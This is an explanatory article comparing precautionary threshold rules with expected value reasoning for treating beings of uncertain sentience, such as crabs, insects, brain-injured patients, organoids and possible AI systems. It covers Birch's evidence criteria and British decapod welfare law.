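# Precautionary thresholds and expected value as rules for attributing sentience under uncertainty

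## Deciding how to treat beings that may not be sentient

Precautionary thresholds and expected value are rival rules for deciding how to treat a being when nobody knows whether it is sentient, that is, whether anything feels good or bad to it. The doubtful cases include crabs and insects, patients who stay unresponsive after a brain injury, human fetuses, laboratory-grown brain tissue, and some present or future AI systems. Under a threshold rule, a being gets protection once the case for its sentience is good enough. Under an expected value rule, its interests count in proportion to the chance that it is sentient, so even an unlikely candidate counts for a little.

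Many restaurants kill crabs by dropping them live into boiling water. They could first stun each crab with an electric current, which makes it insensible, but the equipment costs around £3,500, according to the head of the Shellfish Association of Great Britain, cited in OKDIARIO's *Reino Unido prohíbe hervir langostas y pulpos vivos*. Boiling may cause each crab several minutes of pain if crabs can feel it, but if they can't, the money spent on stunning does nothing for them. Should the law require stunning when we don't know whether crabs feel pain?

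Almost 80% of the British public think it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if the animals feel pain, according to a YouGov poll reported in Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). Proof of whether they feel pain is unlikely to come soon. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) compares conscious experience to the tip of an iceberg, because much of what a brain does is never felt. When a person picks up a cup, for example, their grip tightens and loosens by tiny amounts that they never feel. A crab struggling in hot water may have conscious experience or only unconscious processing, and its struggling could look the same either way.

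Legislators who wait for experts to agree on whether an animal is sentient are still deciding how to treat it in the meantime. IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing Live Lobsters and Crabs* describes a New York City Council bill that would forbid restaurants to put live crustaceans into boiling liquid, with a warning for the first violation and fines of up to $100 after that. The article also notes that experts disagree about how to interpret crustaceans' responses to harm. If the council rejects the bill or lets it lapse in committee while waiting for experts to agree, restaurants can go on boiling live crabs.

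### Four possible outcomes

Sentience here means the capacity for valenced experiences, such as pain and pleasure, which feel bad or good. It requires more than the ability to detect damage but much less than the ability to think. Birch stresses that a being can have experiences without being able to reflect on them or understand that others have them too.

Sentientism is the view that a being matters morally for its own sake if and only if it is sentient. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo explains "for its own sake" by contrasting a person with a painting. We may have a duty not to damage either, but we have the duty about the painting only for the sake of the people who care about it. Sebo accepts sentientism, but he argues only from the claim that sentience is enough for a being to matter in this way. If sentience is not also necessary, protecting a crab that feels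 nothing might still do the crab some good, for example if being alive gives it interests of its own, so the protection would not necessarily be wasted.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in crab sentience is 0.3 thinks crabs probably feel nothing, but may still worry about boiling them. They can make two mistakes. Under-attribution is treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing, and over-attribution is treating a being that feels nothing as if it were sentient. Both terms describe how someone treats a being, regardless of what they believe about it.

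| | The law requires stunning | The law allows live boiling |
|---|---|---|
| Crabs are sentient | Restaurants pay, and crabs escape a painful death | Under-attribution: crabs suffer, and nobody counts it |
| Crabs are not sentient | Over-attribution: restaurants pay, and nobody benefits | Restaurants save the money, and nobody suffers |

The legislator chooses the column without knowing the row.

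Birch opens his book with a patient whose sentience was overlooked. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her clinician presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. Once she could communicate through a keyboard, she described trying to hold her breath to get away from the pain of suction through her mouth. A crab can never report such a mistake, which is some reason to suspect that the same mistake about animals mostly goes unnoticed.

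Under-attributing sentience may be a worse error than over-attributing it, but both can do harm. Birch says that under-attribution tends to bring terrible harms, while the harms of over-attribution are often milder and easier to control. Sebo also thinks that treating someone as an object is worse than treating something as a subject, but he adds that the second mistake is still bad because it can lead people to put objects ahead of subjects.

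That seems right for one crab and one stunner, but it is less secure where protecting one being means abandoning another. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that if under-attributing sentience is "often" the more harmful error, over-attributing it may often be the more harmful one too, and that finding out which tends to be worse depends on the science in dispute. They imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour, a choice that caution alone cannot settle. *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds* goes further and argues that the risks of granting moral status to too many beings may outweigh the risks of granting it to too few.

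### Sebo's three principles

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compares three principles for deciding how to treat beings that may not be sentient. The incautionary principle permits people to treat such a being as non-sentient. The precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. The expected value principle requires them to multiply their probability that the being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo concludes that the precautionary and expected value principles are more plausible than the incautionary one.

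Few philosophers defend the incautionary principle, although the practice of boiling animals alive fits it well enough. The objection is that it lets even the slightest doubt about sentience justify ignoring any harm, however great. It would permit Bainbridge's clinician to skip pain relief whether the credence that Bainbridge was conscious was 0.01 or 0.99. Sebo gives a milder case, in which someone is 90% confident in a theory of mind on which plants feel nothing and 10% confident in a theory on which they feel something. It seems wrong for that person to treat the 10% as zero.

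The opposing argument appeals to liberty. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read him as relying on a precaution of his own, that society should restrict liberty only with enough reason to believe that an action harms another sentient creature. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the boiling. The position is serious, but it is not really the incautionary principle. It is a threshold rule with a high bar, because some evidence short of certainty would count as "enough reason."

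So the dispute is between precaution and expected value. Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, find both in the literature on animals of doubtful sentience. Some writers speak of erring on the side of caution or giving animals the benefit of the doubt, and others use an expected value framework. Knutsson and Munthe count expected value reasoning as a variety of precaution in a broad sense. That usage is reasonable, but it hides the difference between the two approaches, so "precautionary" is used below in a narrower sense that excludes expected value reasoning.

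### The two rules stated exactly

Let *p* be the credence that a being is sentient. Then:

> Threshold rule: if *p* ≥ *t*, the being is owed *X*.

Under the expected value rule, a being's interests in a decision get the weight *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability that the being is sentient and *s* is what is at stake for it if it is.

The threshold rule has two parameters, the bar *t* and the entitlement *X*. A being is owed *X* once *p* reaches *t*, and further increases in *p* change nothing. Below *t*, the rule requires nothing. Sebo's precautionary principle sets *t* barely above zero and makes *X* the treatment due to a sentient being. Other versions, such as Birch's, replace the number with a standard of evidence. Sebo (2024) observes in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* that Birch defends no specific probability.

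The expected value rule has no bar, but it needs more information. It needs a figure for *p*, even a rough one, and it needs *s* in a unit that allows comparison with the cost of protection, *c*. Protection is then worth its cost when *p* × *s* is greater than *c*. (Sebo's 2018 version multiplies *p* by the moral value of the whole being. The version here multiplies it by what one decision puts at stake, which is what a legislator has to weigh.)

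An example with invented numbers shows how the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a restaurant's £3,500 stunner lasts for 5,000 crabs, so stunning costs 70p a crab. Suppose also that stunning a crab before boiling it would be worth £5 if the crab were definitely sentient.

- At *p* = 0.2, the expected benefit is £1 a crab, and the expected value rule favours stunning.
- At *p* = 0.1, the expected benefit is 50p, and the rule goes against stunning. The break-even credence is 0.70 ÷ 5, or 0.14.
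- Now suppose that crabs die much faster than people thought, so that sparing one the boiling is worth only £1. At *p* = 0.2 the expected benefit drops to 20p, and the rule goes against stunning after all.

A threshold rule with *t* = 0.15 and stunning as *X* would require stunning at a credence of 0.2 but not at 0.1, just as the expected value rule does with £5 at stake. But the threshold rule would still require stunning at 0.2 if the stake fell to £1, because it doesn't include *s* or *c*. A defender of thresholds who wants to account for costs has to include them in *X*, for instance by saying that the being is owed only precautions that don't cost too much. The expected value rule also has a threshold, *c* ÷ *s*, but it changes with each decision. The same credence that a crab is sentient might be high enough to require a stunner but too low to require a ban on crab fishing.

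Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use a different pair of numerical examples to distinguish expected value reasoning from precaution in the strict sense. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary expected value reasoning, even though it looks cautious, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 means accepting a worse expected result to rule out the bad outcome, because the expected loss is only 5. On their account, precaution is a distinctive rule only if it sometimes recommends the second kind of trade. The Bainbridge case doesn't require such a trade. Even a small chance that she was conscious, multiplied by what she would suffer, plausibly outweighed any downside of sedating her, so her case supports both rules and doesn't help us choose between them.

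Both rules take *p* as given and are used to decide how to treat the being, so neither requires anyone to believe that it is sentient. Knutsson and Munthe point out that arguments of this sort for extending moral concern to animals are meant to guard against the possibility that the animals are sentient, and don't include the premise that they are. Sebo thinks that plants are not sentient but should still get some moral consideration because they might be. This is consistent, just as it is consistent to insure a house that probably won't burn down.

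Official language tends to blur the difference between judging that an animal is sentient and deciding to protect it. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* quotes the British government as saying that decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and prawns) "are sentient beings capable of experiencing pain and suffering". That may be true, but a government could justify a stunning requirement with a far weaker claim, such as that these animals might be sentient. A scientist who thinks the evidence supports only the weaker claim has not given a reason to boil crabs alive.

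### What crossing a threshold sets off

The blank marked *X* causes more confusion than the one marked *t*. At least three different things can go into it.

The most demanding response is full treatment as sentient, which means that once *p* reaches *t*, the being's interests count exactly as they would if *p* were 1. Sebo's 2018 precautionary principle takes this form. Applied to crabs, it would require more than stunning. Any moral objection to trapping, shipping live and eating crabs that certainly felt pain would apply equally to actual crabs.

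Protective law usually gives the beings it covers less than that, and how much less depends on the statute. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) explains that the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 legally recognised decapods as sentient beings. A statement by the Shellfish Association of Great Britain (SAGB, 2026) says that the animal welfare acts of the United States and the European Union do not count crustaceans as animals. Yet British recognition did not by itself end live boiling. Restaurant Online reported that in December 2025 the government committed to guidance for England stating that live boiling is not an acceptable method under existing slaughter rules. Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) called the change a ban, but The Staff Canteen pointed out that the government's strategy contained neither a ban nor a timetable.

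Wales took longer. Its 2014 regulations forbid causing an animal avoidable pain when killing it, but campaigners felt the regulations did not clearly cover lobsters, according to Neve in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*. The Welsh Government called live boiling unacceptable only after the Animal Law Foundation, a charity, wrote to it with the support of 42 organisations and legal experts. For about three years, crabs in Britain had passed a legal threshold but could still be boiled alive.

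Another approach is to impose a duty to consider precautions. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate when the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to design precautions. He holds that it is then reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk the candidate's suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Read literally, this requires only that somebody consider the question. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note this, and charitably take Birch to mean that people must consider it responsibly and act on the answer. Even so, candidacy alone does not require any kitchen to use a stunner. Birch supports that requirement with a further judgement that banning slaughter methods which needlessly prolong suffering is proportionate, and he offers this judgement as a proposal for public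 debate.

Disagreements about how high the bar should be are often disagreements about how to treat beings that clear it. Sebo would set the bar no higher than a one in a thousand chance that a being matters, but he asks only for "at least some moral consideration" above it, so his position is less extreme than it may sound. One of his chapter titles, "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do," makes this less clear. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine several views that Sebo treats as possibly correct, including that all beings who matter carry equal weight and that their welfare adds up. On those views, a runaway trolley should hit a human stranger rather than two ants. The chapter title would strengthen that case if taken literally, though they doubt that Sebo means it that way. A bar of one in a thousand is very hard to defend if every being above it must receive full treatment,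 but a person who gives such beings only some consideration can accept the same bar, count the ants for a little, and still save the stranger.

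## Evidence thresholds: when a being counts as possibly sentient

A rule that protects a being once *p* ≥ *t* is hard to apply to crabs, because scientists have no agreed way to measure *p*. Jonathan Birch avoids this problem by setting a threshold for the evidence instead, and he has published three versions of his rule. The first, from 2017, could extend legal protection to thousands of species after one good experiment. The second, from 2021, counts evidence of eight kinds, and the British government cited it when extending a bill to crabs. The third, from 2024, drops the count so that it can also cover human patients, brain tissue and AI systems.

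### One indicator in one species

Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, set out to explain what giving animals the benefit of the doubt means in practice, and where it leaves the burden of proof. His answer has two parts:

> BAR: for the purposes of animal protection law ...

> ACT: protective law should aim to cover every animal that meets BAR.

An order is a rank in biological classification, wider than a family and narrower than a class. Flies and mosquitoes belong to one order, and crabs, lobsters and shrimps belong to another, the decapods. BAR supplies *t* and ACT supplies *X*, so a person can agree that the evidence about crabs is good enough and still argue about how the law should treat them.

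BAR is easy to meet. If hermit crabs tolerated an electric shock in a good shell but abandoned a poor shell at the same shock, they would seem to be weighing the shock against the shell, which a simple reflex would not do. One well-run experiment showing this in one species would be enough to meet BAR for all decapods. That is about 15,000 species, according to *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021).

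This leap has a practical defence. Biologists will never test 15,000 species one at a time, and nobody expects them to do so for mammals, where much of the evidence comes from the laboratory rat. British law on animal experiments shows what can happen without the leap. The law began to protect the common octopus in 1993 but did not cover other cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) until 2012, so in the intervening years a researcher could have avoided the rules by switching to a different species of octopus.

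In one of the eighteen commentaries that *Animal Sentience* published on Birch's article, Culum Brown called for a phylogenetic approach, which means reasoning from the evolutionary tree. An order is a poor substitute for that tree, because taxonomists draw its boundaries for their own purposes, and a trait may occur in only part of an order or extend beyond it. Bees, wasps and ants form a single order. Most of the evidence about it comes from fairly large social bees and wasps, but most of its species are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. These would meet BAR because of results from bees. BAR can also err the other way by excluding an order that nobody has studied, even if its closest relatives have all met the bar.

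Other commentators thought Birch had defined evidence too narrowly. Heather Browning argued that anecdotes can be evidence, and Rachael Brown argued that a finding can be scientific without being statistically significant. Anil Seth and Zoltan Dienes recommended Bayesian statistics, which turn evidence into probabilities. Admitting anecdotes would allow more animals to meet the threshold, while reasoning from the evolutionary tree would add some animals and exclude others.

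### Eight criteria and a grade

The British environment department, Defra, commissioned the 2021 review amid debate about whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods and decapods. Birch, Browning and three co-authors drew on more than 300 scientific studies. They gave up the idea that one indicator is enough, and adapted a list that a working party on medical ethics drew up for vertebrates in 1991. The old list included opioid receptors, for instance, although an invertebrate might dull its pain with some other chemical.

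The new list has eight criteria. The columns on the right give the team's confidence that octopuses and true crabs satisfy each one.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Very high | High |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low |
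| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own neurotransmitters change its response to harm | High | Very high |
| 5. The animal trades off harm against reward | Medium | Low |
| 6. It protects an injured spot flexibly, for example by guarding or rubbing it | Very high | Very high |
| 7. It learns to link harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm | Very high | High |
| 8. When injured, it values painkillers or anaesthetics, for example by choosing the place where it can get them | High | Very low |

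Birch and colleagues insist that no single criterion proves sentience. The first, having nociceptors, is especially weak. In one experiment they describe, severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches and acid but not from a gentle touch, even though the arms had no brain to feel pain with. The behavioural criteria are meant to identify responses that need central processing, such as weighing an electric shock against the quality of a shell on a common scale. They find the eighth criterion the most compelling on its own, since it is hard to see why an injured animal would seek out a painkiller if the injury didn't bother it.

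They also checked the list against animals at either extreme. Laboratory rats satisfy all eight criteria, and jellyfish and sea anemones convincingly satisfy none.

To get from the list to a verdict, the team counts the criteria that an animal satisfies with high or very high confidence:

- 7 or 8: very strong evidence of sentience
- 5 or 6: strong evidence
- 3 or 4: substantial evidence
- 2: some evidence
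- 0 or 1: sentience unknown or unlikely

An animal that satisfies five or more criteria should count as sentient in welfare law. If it satisfies three or four, it may still be reasonable to include it, for example if its close relatives satisfy more. Octopuses satisfy seven criteria and true crabs five. Lobsters and crayfish satisfy three, and penaeid shrimps, which people farm commercially, satisfy only the first.

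A low rating in the table means that the evidence is thin, not that the animal probably lacks the trait. The team could not say with high confidence that any group of cephalopods or decapods failed any criterion. Researchers have studied octopuses and true crabs for years, while, as *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* puts it, shrimps "have barely been studied". So the count partly reflects how much scientists have studied an animal.

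This explains why the team recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods, including penaeid shrimps, which met only one criterion. A law covering only the high-scoring groups would favour the animals that laboratories study most. But the recommendation then depends on an inference from crabs to shrimps, and the number of criteria met does not measure how strong that inference is. Critics of BAR were worried by the same kind of inference, though here it starts from stronger evidence.

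The authors considered weighting each criterion numerically but decided against it because the weights would be partly arbitrary. They call the grading scheme a rule of thumb and never convert a grade into a probability.

### What the grade did in British law

The government accepted half of the recommendation. On 19 November 2021 it confirmed that its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill would cover cephalopods and decapods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The amendment in UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021) added the two groups to the definition of "animal". The bill became law on 28 April 2022, according to the *Explanatory Notes* (2022).

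Lord Goldsmith, then the animal welfare minister, said that "the science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain" (quoted in a notice of the *Review of the Evidence of Sentience*). This claims more than the review does. The review states that nobody can prove invertebrate sentience beyond reasonable doubt, and the only molluscs it assessed were cephalopods, not snails or mussels.

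The Act itself requires little of people who handle crabs. It set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which questions whether ministers have given due consideration to how their policies affect animal welfare (Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law*, 2022). Because crabs passed the evidence threshold, government departments are expected to consider their welfare when making policy.

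Birch and colleagues also wanted decapods to count as animals under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty. That Act lets ministers add invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering, and the team thought the evidence was good enough. Yet the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026) still lists the 2006 Act as covering only vertebrates. Decapods are also missing from the law on animal experiments, so a scientist may subject a crab to a painful procedure without a licence or an ethical review. The Committee calls such gaps "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" and wants Parliament to use the 2022 definition throughout. Its opinion is not binding, and the Committee notes that the government need not respond to it.

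The most practical consequence for crabs has come from rules that were already in force. British regulations on killing forbid causing invertebrates avoidable pain, but don't specify which invertebrates can feel pain or which methods are acceptable. Campaigners used the 2022 Act to fill this gap, according to UK Human Rights Blog. They argued that live boiling was already illegal because a competent person can split a lobster in no more than ten seconds, so the longer suffering that boiling causes an animal now recognised as sentient is avoidable. Restaurant Online reported that campaigners threatened Defra with legal action on these grounds before the government promised its guidance.

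Progress since then has been slow. SAGB's *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026) shows that the shellfish industry was still waiting for the guidance in January, and the Committee's opinion, updated in April, records no guidance on humane killing. Evidence that decapods may feel pain does not show how fishing crews should store them, and ministers have also promised more research. Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare* reports that the English strategy includes work on how live decapods fare in the supply chain. Neve reported in July 2026 that the government in Wales had said an expert committee would review how people catch, land and handle the animals across the United Kingdom.

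Ministers can extend the 2022 Act to other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. Section 5 sets no standard of evidence for doing so, but the *Commentary on provisions of Act* describes a minister who "considers that a certain type of invertebrate" is sentient. If this means the minister must believe the animal is sentient, the standard is stricter than any of Birch's rules, none of which requires that belief.

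### Defending and refining the five-of-eight line

Why should five criteria be enough for legal protection? Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, observe that the line had received little defence, and offer one from history. (One of the four authors, Alexandra Schnell, also worked on the 2021 review.)

In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, apart from those used in research and farming. Fischer and colleagues scored what scientists knew about birds at the end of 1969 on the eight criteria. Birds would have satisfied three with high confidence, mostly because of studies on pigeons. Nobody had tested whether birds trade off harm against reward, or whether they value painkillers when injured. The argument is that if Americans were right to protect birds on that evidence, a standard requiring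 five criteria can hardly be too lax.

Insects do well by comparison. An earlier review using the same list found that two orders of adult insects, flies with mosquitoes and cockroaches with termites, each satisfy six criteria. Insects satisfy seven when scored as a single class, as birds were. Part of the difference comes from pooling evidence, since the evidence of trade-offs comes from flies and the evidence of wound-tending comes from cockroaches. Together they satisfy one more criterion than either does alone. Wider groups therefore tend to score higher, even though no individual insect has more of the traits.

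Someone might object that people in 1970 had good reason to think birds sentient without reading any research, and that we approve of the decision for that reason. Fischer and colleagues reply that the idea of birds as automata was far more respectable then. Many psychologists were behaviourists, and many scientists thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex (the layered outer part of a mammal's brain), neither of which birds have. This reply only partly answers the objection. We now know how the evidence turned out, so it is hard to tell whether we admire the lawmakers' reasoning or only the result. Lawmakers also exempted farmed birds, whose protection would have cost the most, so the case supports a low evidence threshold for cheap measures better than for expensive ones.

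Another challenge is that some beings satisfy several criteria but supposedly feel nothing. Unconscious people have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and pathways between them, and they respond to painkillers. They therefore meet four criteria, which counts as "substantial evidence" on the 2021 scale. Rats that have lost the use of their upper brain still protect injured body parts, and cats in the same state can learn simple associations. Fischer and colleagues answer that these cases would refute a conclusive test of sentience, but that a precautionary test accepts some false positives to miss fewer animals that suffer. They could have added that an unconscious person is an odd counterexample, because sentience is a capacity that someone under anaesthetic usually still has.

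False positives still have drawbacks, and Fischer and colleagues suggest how to reduce them. At present an animal scores zero on a criterion both when nobody has looked for the trait and when good studies have found it missing. Only the second case is evidence against sentience, so they want the framework to distinguish the two. This would change little for insects so far, because Fischer and colleagues know of only one relevant negative study, on whether bees and their relatives value painkillers.

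Fischer and colleagues also consider weighting the criteria differently. A preference for painkillers might be worth up to two points, for example, and associative learning only one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the available points. If every other criterion stayed at one point, octopuses would move from seven out of eight to eight out of nine, and true crabs from five out of eight to five out of nine. Birch and colleagues had avoided such numbers because they considered them arbitrary. Fischer and colleagues reply that the exact values matter less than being able to vary them and see whether the verdict changes. That seems right, since counting every criterion equally is also a choice of weights.

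Their remaining proposal, to give a species some credit for traits found in its relatives, raises the complaint about orders again. Fleas score badly on the first criterion because nobody has good data on their nociceptors. But fleas are among the closest relatives of flies, the genes behind nociception are ancient, and every insect studied so far has some of them, so it would be reasonable to give fleas some credit. Other traits evolve and disappear too often to support this inference. Within one subfamily of bees, a complex form of social life evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve times, so finding it in one species is weak evidence that the next has it. Nobody thinks social life is a sign of sentience, but a trait on the list could have a similar history.

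Fischer and colleagues doubt that any of this would overturn the case for taking some precautions with insects, though it might change which precautions to take. They also hold legal protection to a higher standard of evidence than private moral caution, because laws bind everyone under threat of penalty. So a biologist who doubts that flies feel pain can oppose a law protecting them and still anaesthetise the flies in her laboratory.

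### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

The eight criteria suit crabs and insects. They are less use for a fetus or a patient with a brain injury, where the evidence takes other forms. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes to replace the question "Is it sentient?" with a question that people can answer now: is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither? He defines both terms in full in *Converging on Precautions*, the sixth chapter of *The Edge of Sentience*:

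A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence (a) implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting the system, and (b) is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and to design and assess precautions.

A system is an investigation priority if it falls short of being a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly lead people to recognise it as one, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

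Birch acknowledges that the word "irresponsible" involves a value judgement. Two scientists could agree on every fact about an animal and still disagree about whether ignoring its possible sentience would be irresponsible. He tries to limit that disagreement by fixing which theories of sentience people have to take seriously. Scientists don't agree on which theory is correct, but he thinks they can agree on which ones are realistic, and he calls this agreement a meta-consensus. It covers five positions on what a brain needs for sentience. Two of them focus on the midbrain, a region below the cortex that all vertebrates have.

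| Position | What sentience requires | Some theorists Birch places there |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms found only in primate brains, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex | Rolls |
| R2 | Mechanisms special to the neocortex, so only mammals are sentient | Eccles, Hameroff |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or other brain mechanisms that do the same job in other animals | Dehaene, Lau, Lamme |
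| R4 | Mechanisms centred on the midbrain, so only vertebrates are sentient | Merker, Panksepp (who could also accept R5) |
| R5 | Mechanisms centred on the midbrain, or others that do the same job in other animals | Barron and Klein |

Birch excludes views outside the range from R1 to R5. The view that sentience requires language lies beyond R1, and Birch leaves it out because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced at the time. People born without a cerebellum have trouble with movement but can otherwise develop normal cognition. This is evidence against the idea that sentience belongs to whichever part of the brain has the most neurons, since the cerebellum has 69 billion and the cortex 16 billion. The views that a spinal cord can feel without a brain, and that any living tissue might feel, lie beyond R5. Birch thinks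 these are worth discussing in a seminar but have too little evidence to guide policy.

He presents the five as running from the least to the most inclusive, and expects everyone to accept that ordering. It holds for vertebrates but not for invertebrates. R3 allows an octopus to be sentient if some part of its brain performs the functions of a neocortex. R4 includes more kinds of vertebrate brain than R3 but rules out every invertebrate.

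The meta-consensus also requires more of dissenters than Birch suggests. He says that people who believe any living tissue could be sentient can accept it, as long as they recognise that their view is speculative. Some of them will, but a person who thinks the evidence already favours that view would have to give up the claim in dispute. Daniel West's *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* (2026), a commentary on the book, does without one, judging by its title.

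The test rules out brain-dead patients most firmly. A brain-dead patient's heart and lungs may keep working for a time, and the spinal cord may still produce reflexes, but that is not enough for sentience on any of the five positions, so the patient is not a candidate. The patient is not an investigation priority either, since no likely discovery about the spinal cord would change the verdict. Surgeons may therefore take organs from registered donors, and courts do not hear arguments that the remaining tissue might feel something. Families and hospitals do dispute in court whether doctors diagnosed brain death correctly. Kate Bainbridge's case was different because her brain was alive during the five months she lay unresponsive.

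A crab, by contrast, meets both conditions. R1, R2 and R4 all imply that it feels nothing, but R3 and R5 leave the matter open, because some part of a crab's brain may do what a neocortex or a midbrain does in a vertebrate. The five criteria that true crabs satisfy are evidence that this possibility is realistic, which meets the first condition. Researchers also know enough to compare boiling with stunning and spiking, which meets the second. Whoever is responsible for killing a crab must then consider which precautions would be proportionate, and Birch has a separate procedure for deciding this, the PARC tests. This duty depends on the evidence, so even a cook who is sure that crabs feel nothing has it.

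The nematode is harder to place. These are roundworms, and the best-known species has 302 neurons. R1, R2 and R4 rule it out, as they do the crab. On R3 and R5, everything depends on whether so small a nervous system contains anything that does the job of a neocortex or a midbrain. The definitions allow three answers:

- If there is good evidence that it does, and researchers can tell what harms the worm, then the nematode is a candidate.
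- If the evidence is too thin to say but more research could plausibly settle it, the nematode is an investigation priority, because farmers kill nematodes with pesticides.
- If there is clear evidence that it contains nothing of the kind, it is neither.

Neither the worm's small size nor our inability to prove that it feels nothing settles whether it counts as possibly sentient. Birch rejects "inability to conclusively rule out" as a standard because, given what we know now, it would exclude nothing.

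Birch also rejects the demand that a being be probably sentient. He says that protecting only animals we know or strongly believe to be sentient licenses negligence. His threshold therefore lies somewhere between a bare possibility and a probability above one half, and he declines to put a number on it. Similarly, Fischer and colleagues point out that no supporter of the five-of-eight line claims that meeting five criteria raises the probability of sentience above any particular value.

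No number could capture Birch's standard, because of its second condition. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that crabs are sentient, and the same credence for a marine worm that hardly anyone has studied. A rule of the form *p* ≥ *t* must treat the two alike, whatever the value of *t*. Under Birch's test the crab can be a candidate while the worm is not, because nobody yet knows what would make the worm's life better or worse. Birch wants people to gather the missing evidence about such animals "as a matter of urgency" rather than guess at what might help.

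## Where the threshold should lie

Almost everyone agrees that people should avoid excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but Fischer and colleagues point out that what this requires in practice depends on which risks count as excessive. A probability threshold of one half would exclude every animal that probably feels nothing, and a threshold just above zero might include bacteria. Birch and Sebo both favor a low threshold. The usual reason for a low threshold is that under-attribution and over-attribution are not equally bad.

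### The asymmetry argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

Treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing risks causing it grave suffering. This is usually a worse mistake than treating a being that feels nothing as if it were sentient, which uses up resources such as money and time. So people should start protecting a being while the chance that it is sentient is still low.

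In *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, Kaczmarek (2026) finds versions of the precautionary principle in debates about animals, fetuses, laboratory-grown brain tissue and AI. Philosophers have also used it to answer the question of how anyone can know that other people are conscious.

The first premise holds only where something we do would hurt the being if it were sentient. If crabs feel anything, boiling water presumably hurts them. But if a chatbot felt something, nobody knows whether answering emails all day would be unpleasant, pleasant or neither, so ignoring its sentience might do it no harm.

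The third premise could mean that under-attribution does more damage each time, or that it happens more often. Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long, who argue that some AI systems will deserve moral consideration by 2030, think both may be true. They suspect that people are more prone to deny animals human-like traits than to imagine traits that aren't there, partly because denial makes animals easier to exploit. Birch likewise thinks decision makers have often ignored serious risks because they were too sure that a being felt nothing. But the historical record reveals under-attribution more readily than over-attribution. Kate Bainbridge recovered and told people what her clinician had missed, whereas a being that felt nothing could never report that precautions had been wasted on it.

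Even if all three premises are true, they show which way to move the threshold but not how far. If under-attribution is nine times as bad as over-attribution, protecting a being breaks even at a 1 in 10 chance of sentience. For protection to break even at 1 in 1,000, under-attribution would have to be 999 times as bad.

### Where over-attribution is expensive

Stunning a crab might cost pennies, which makes the second premise look safer than it is. Medical research is a harder case. Brain organoids are small pieces of neural tissue grown in the laboratory. An interview with Birch by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, covers both the hope that they could replace animal testing and the risk that they could be sentient too. Suppose an ethics committee stops an organoid study because the tissue might feel something, and the laboratory goes back to using rats. If the organoids felt nothing,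 the committee's caution has made rats suffer for no benefit, and it may also have delayed a treatment for patients in pain. Over-attribution would then have caused the kind of harm that the low bar was supposed to prevent.

According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Birch counts an organoid as a sentience candidate only if it has a functioning brainstem or an artificial equivalent. This threshold limits the drawbacks of precaution because researchers can go on using simpler organoids in place of animals.

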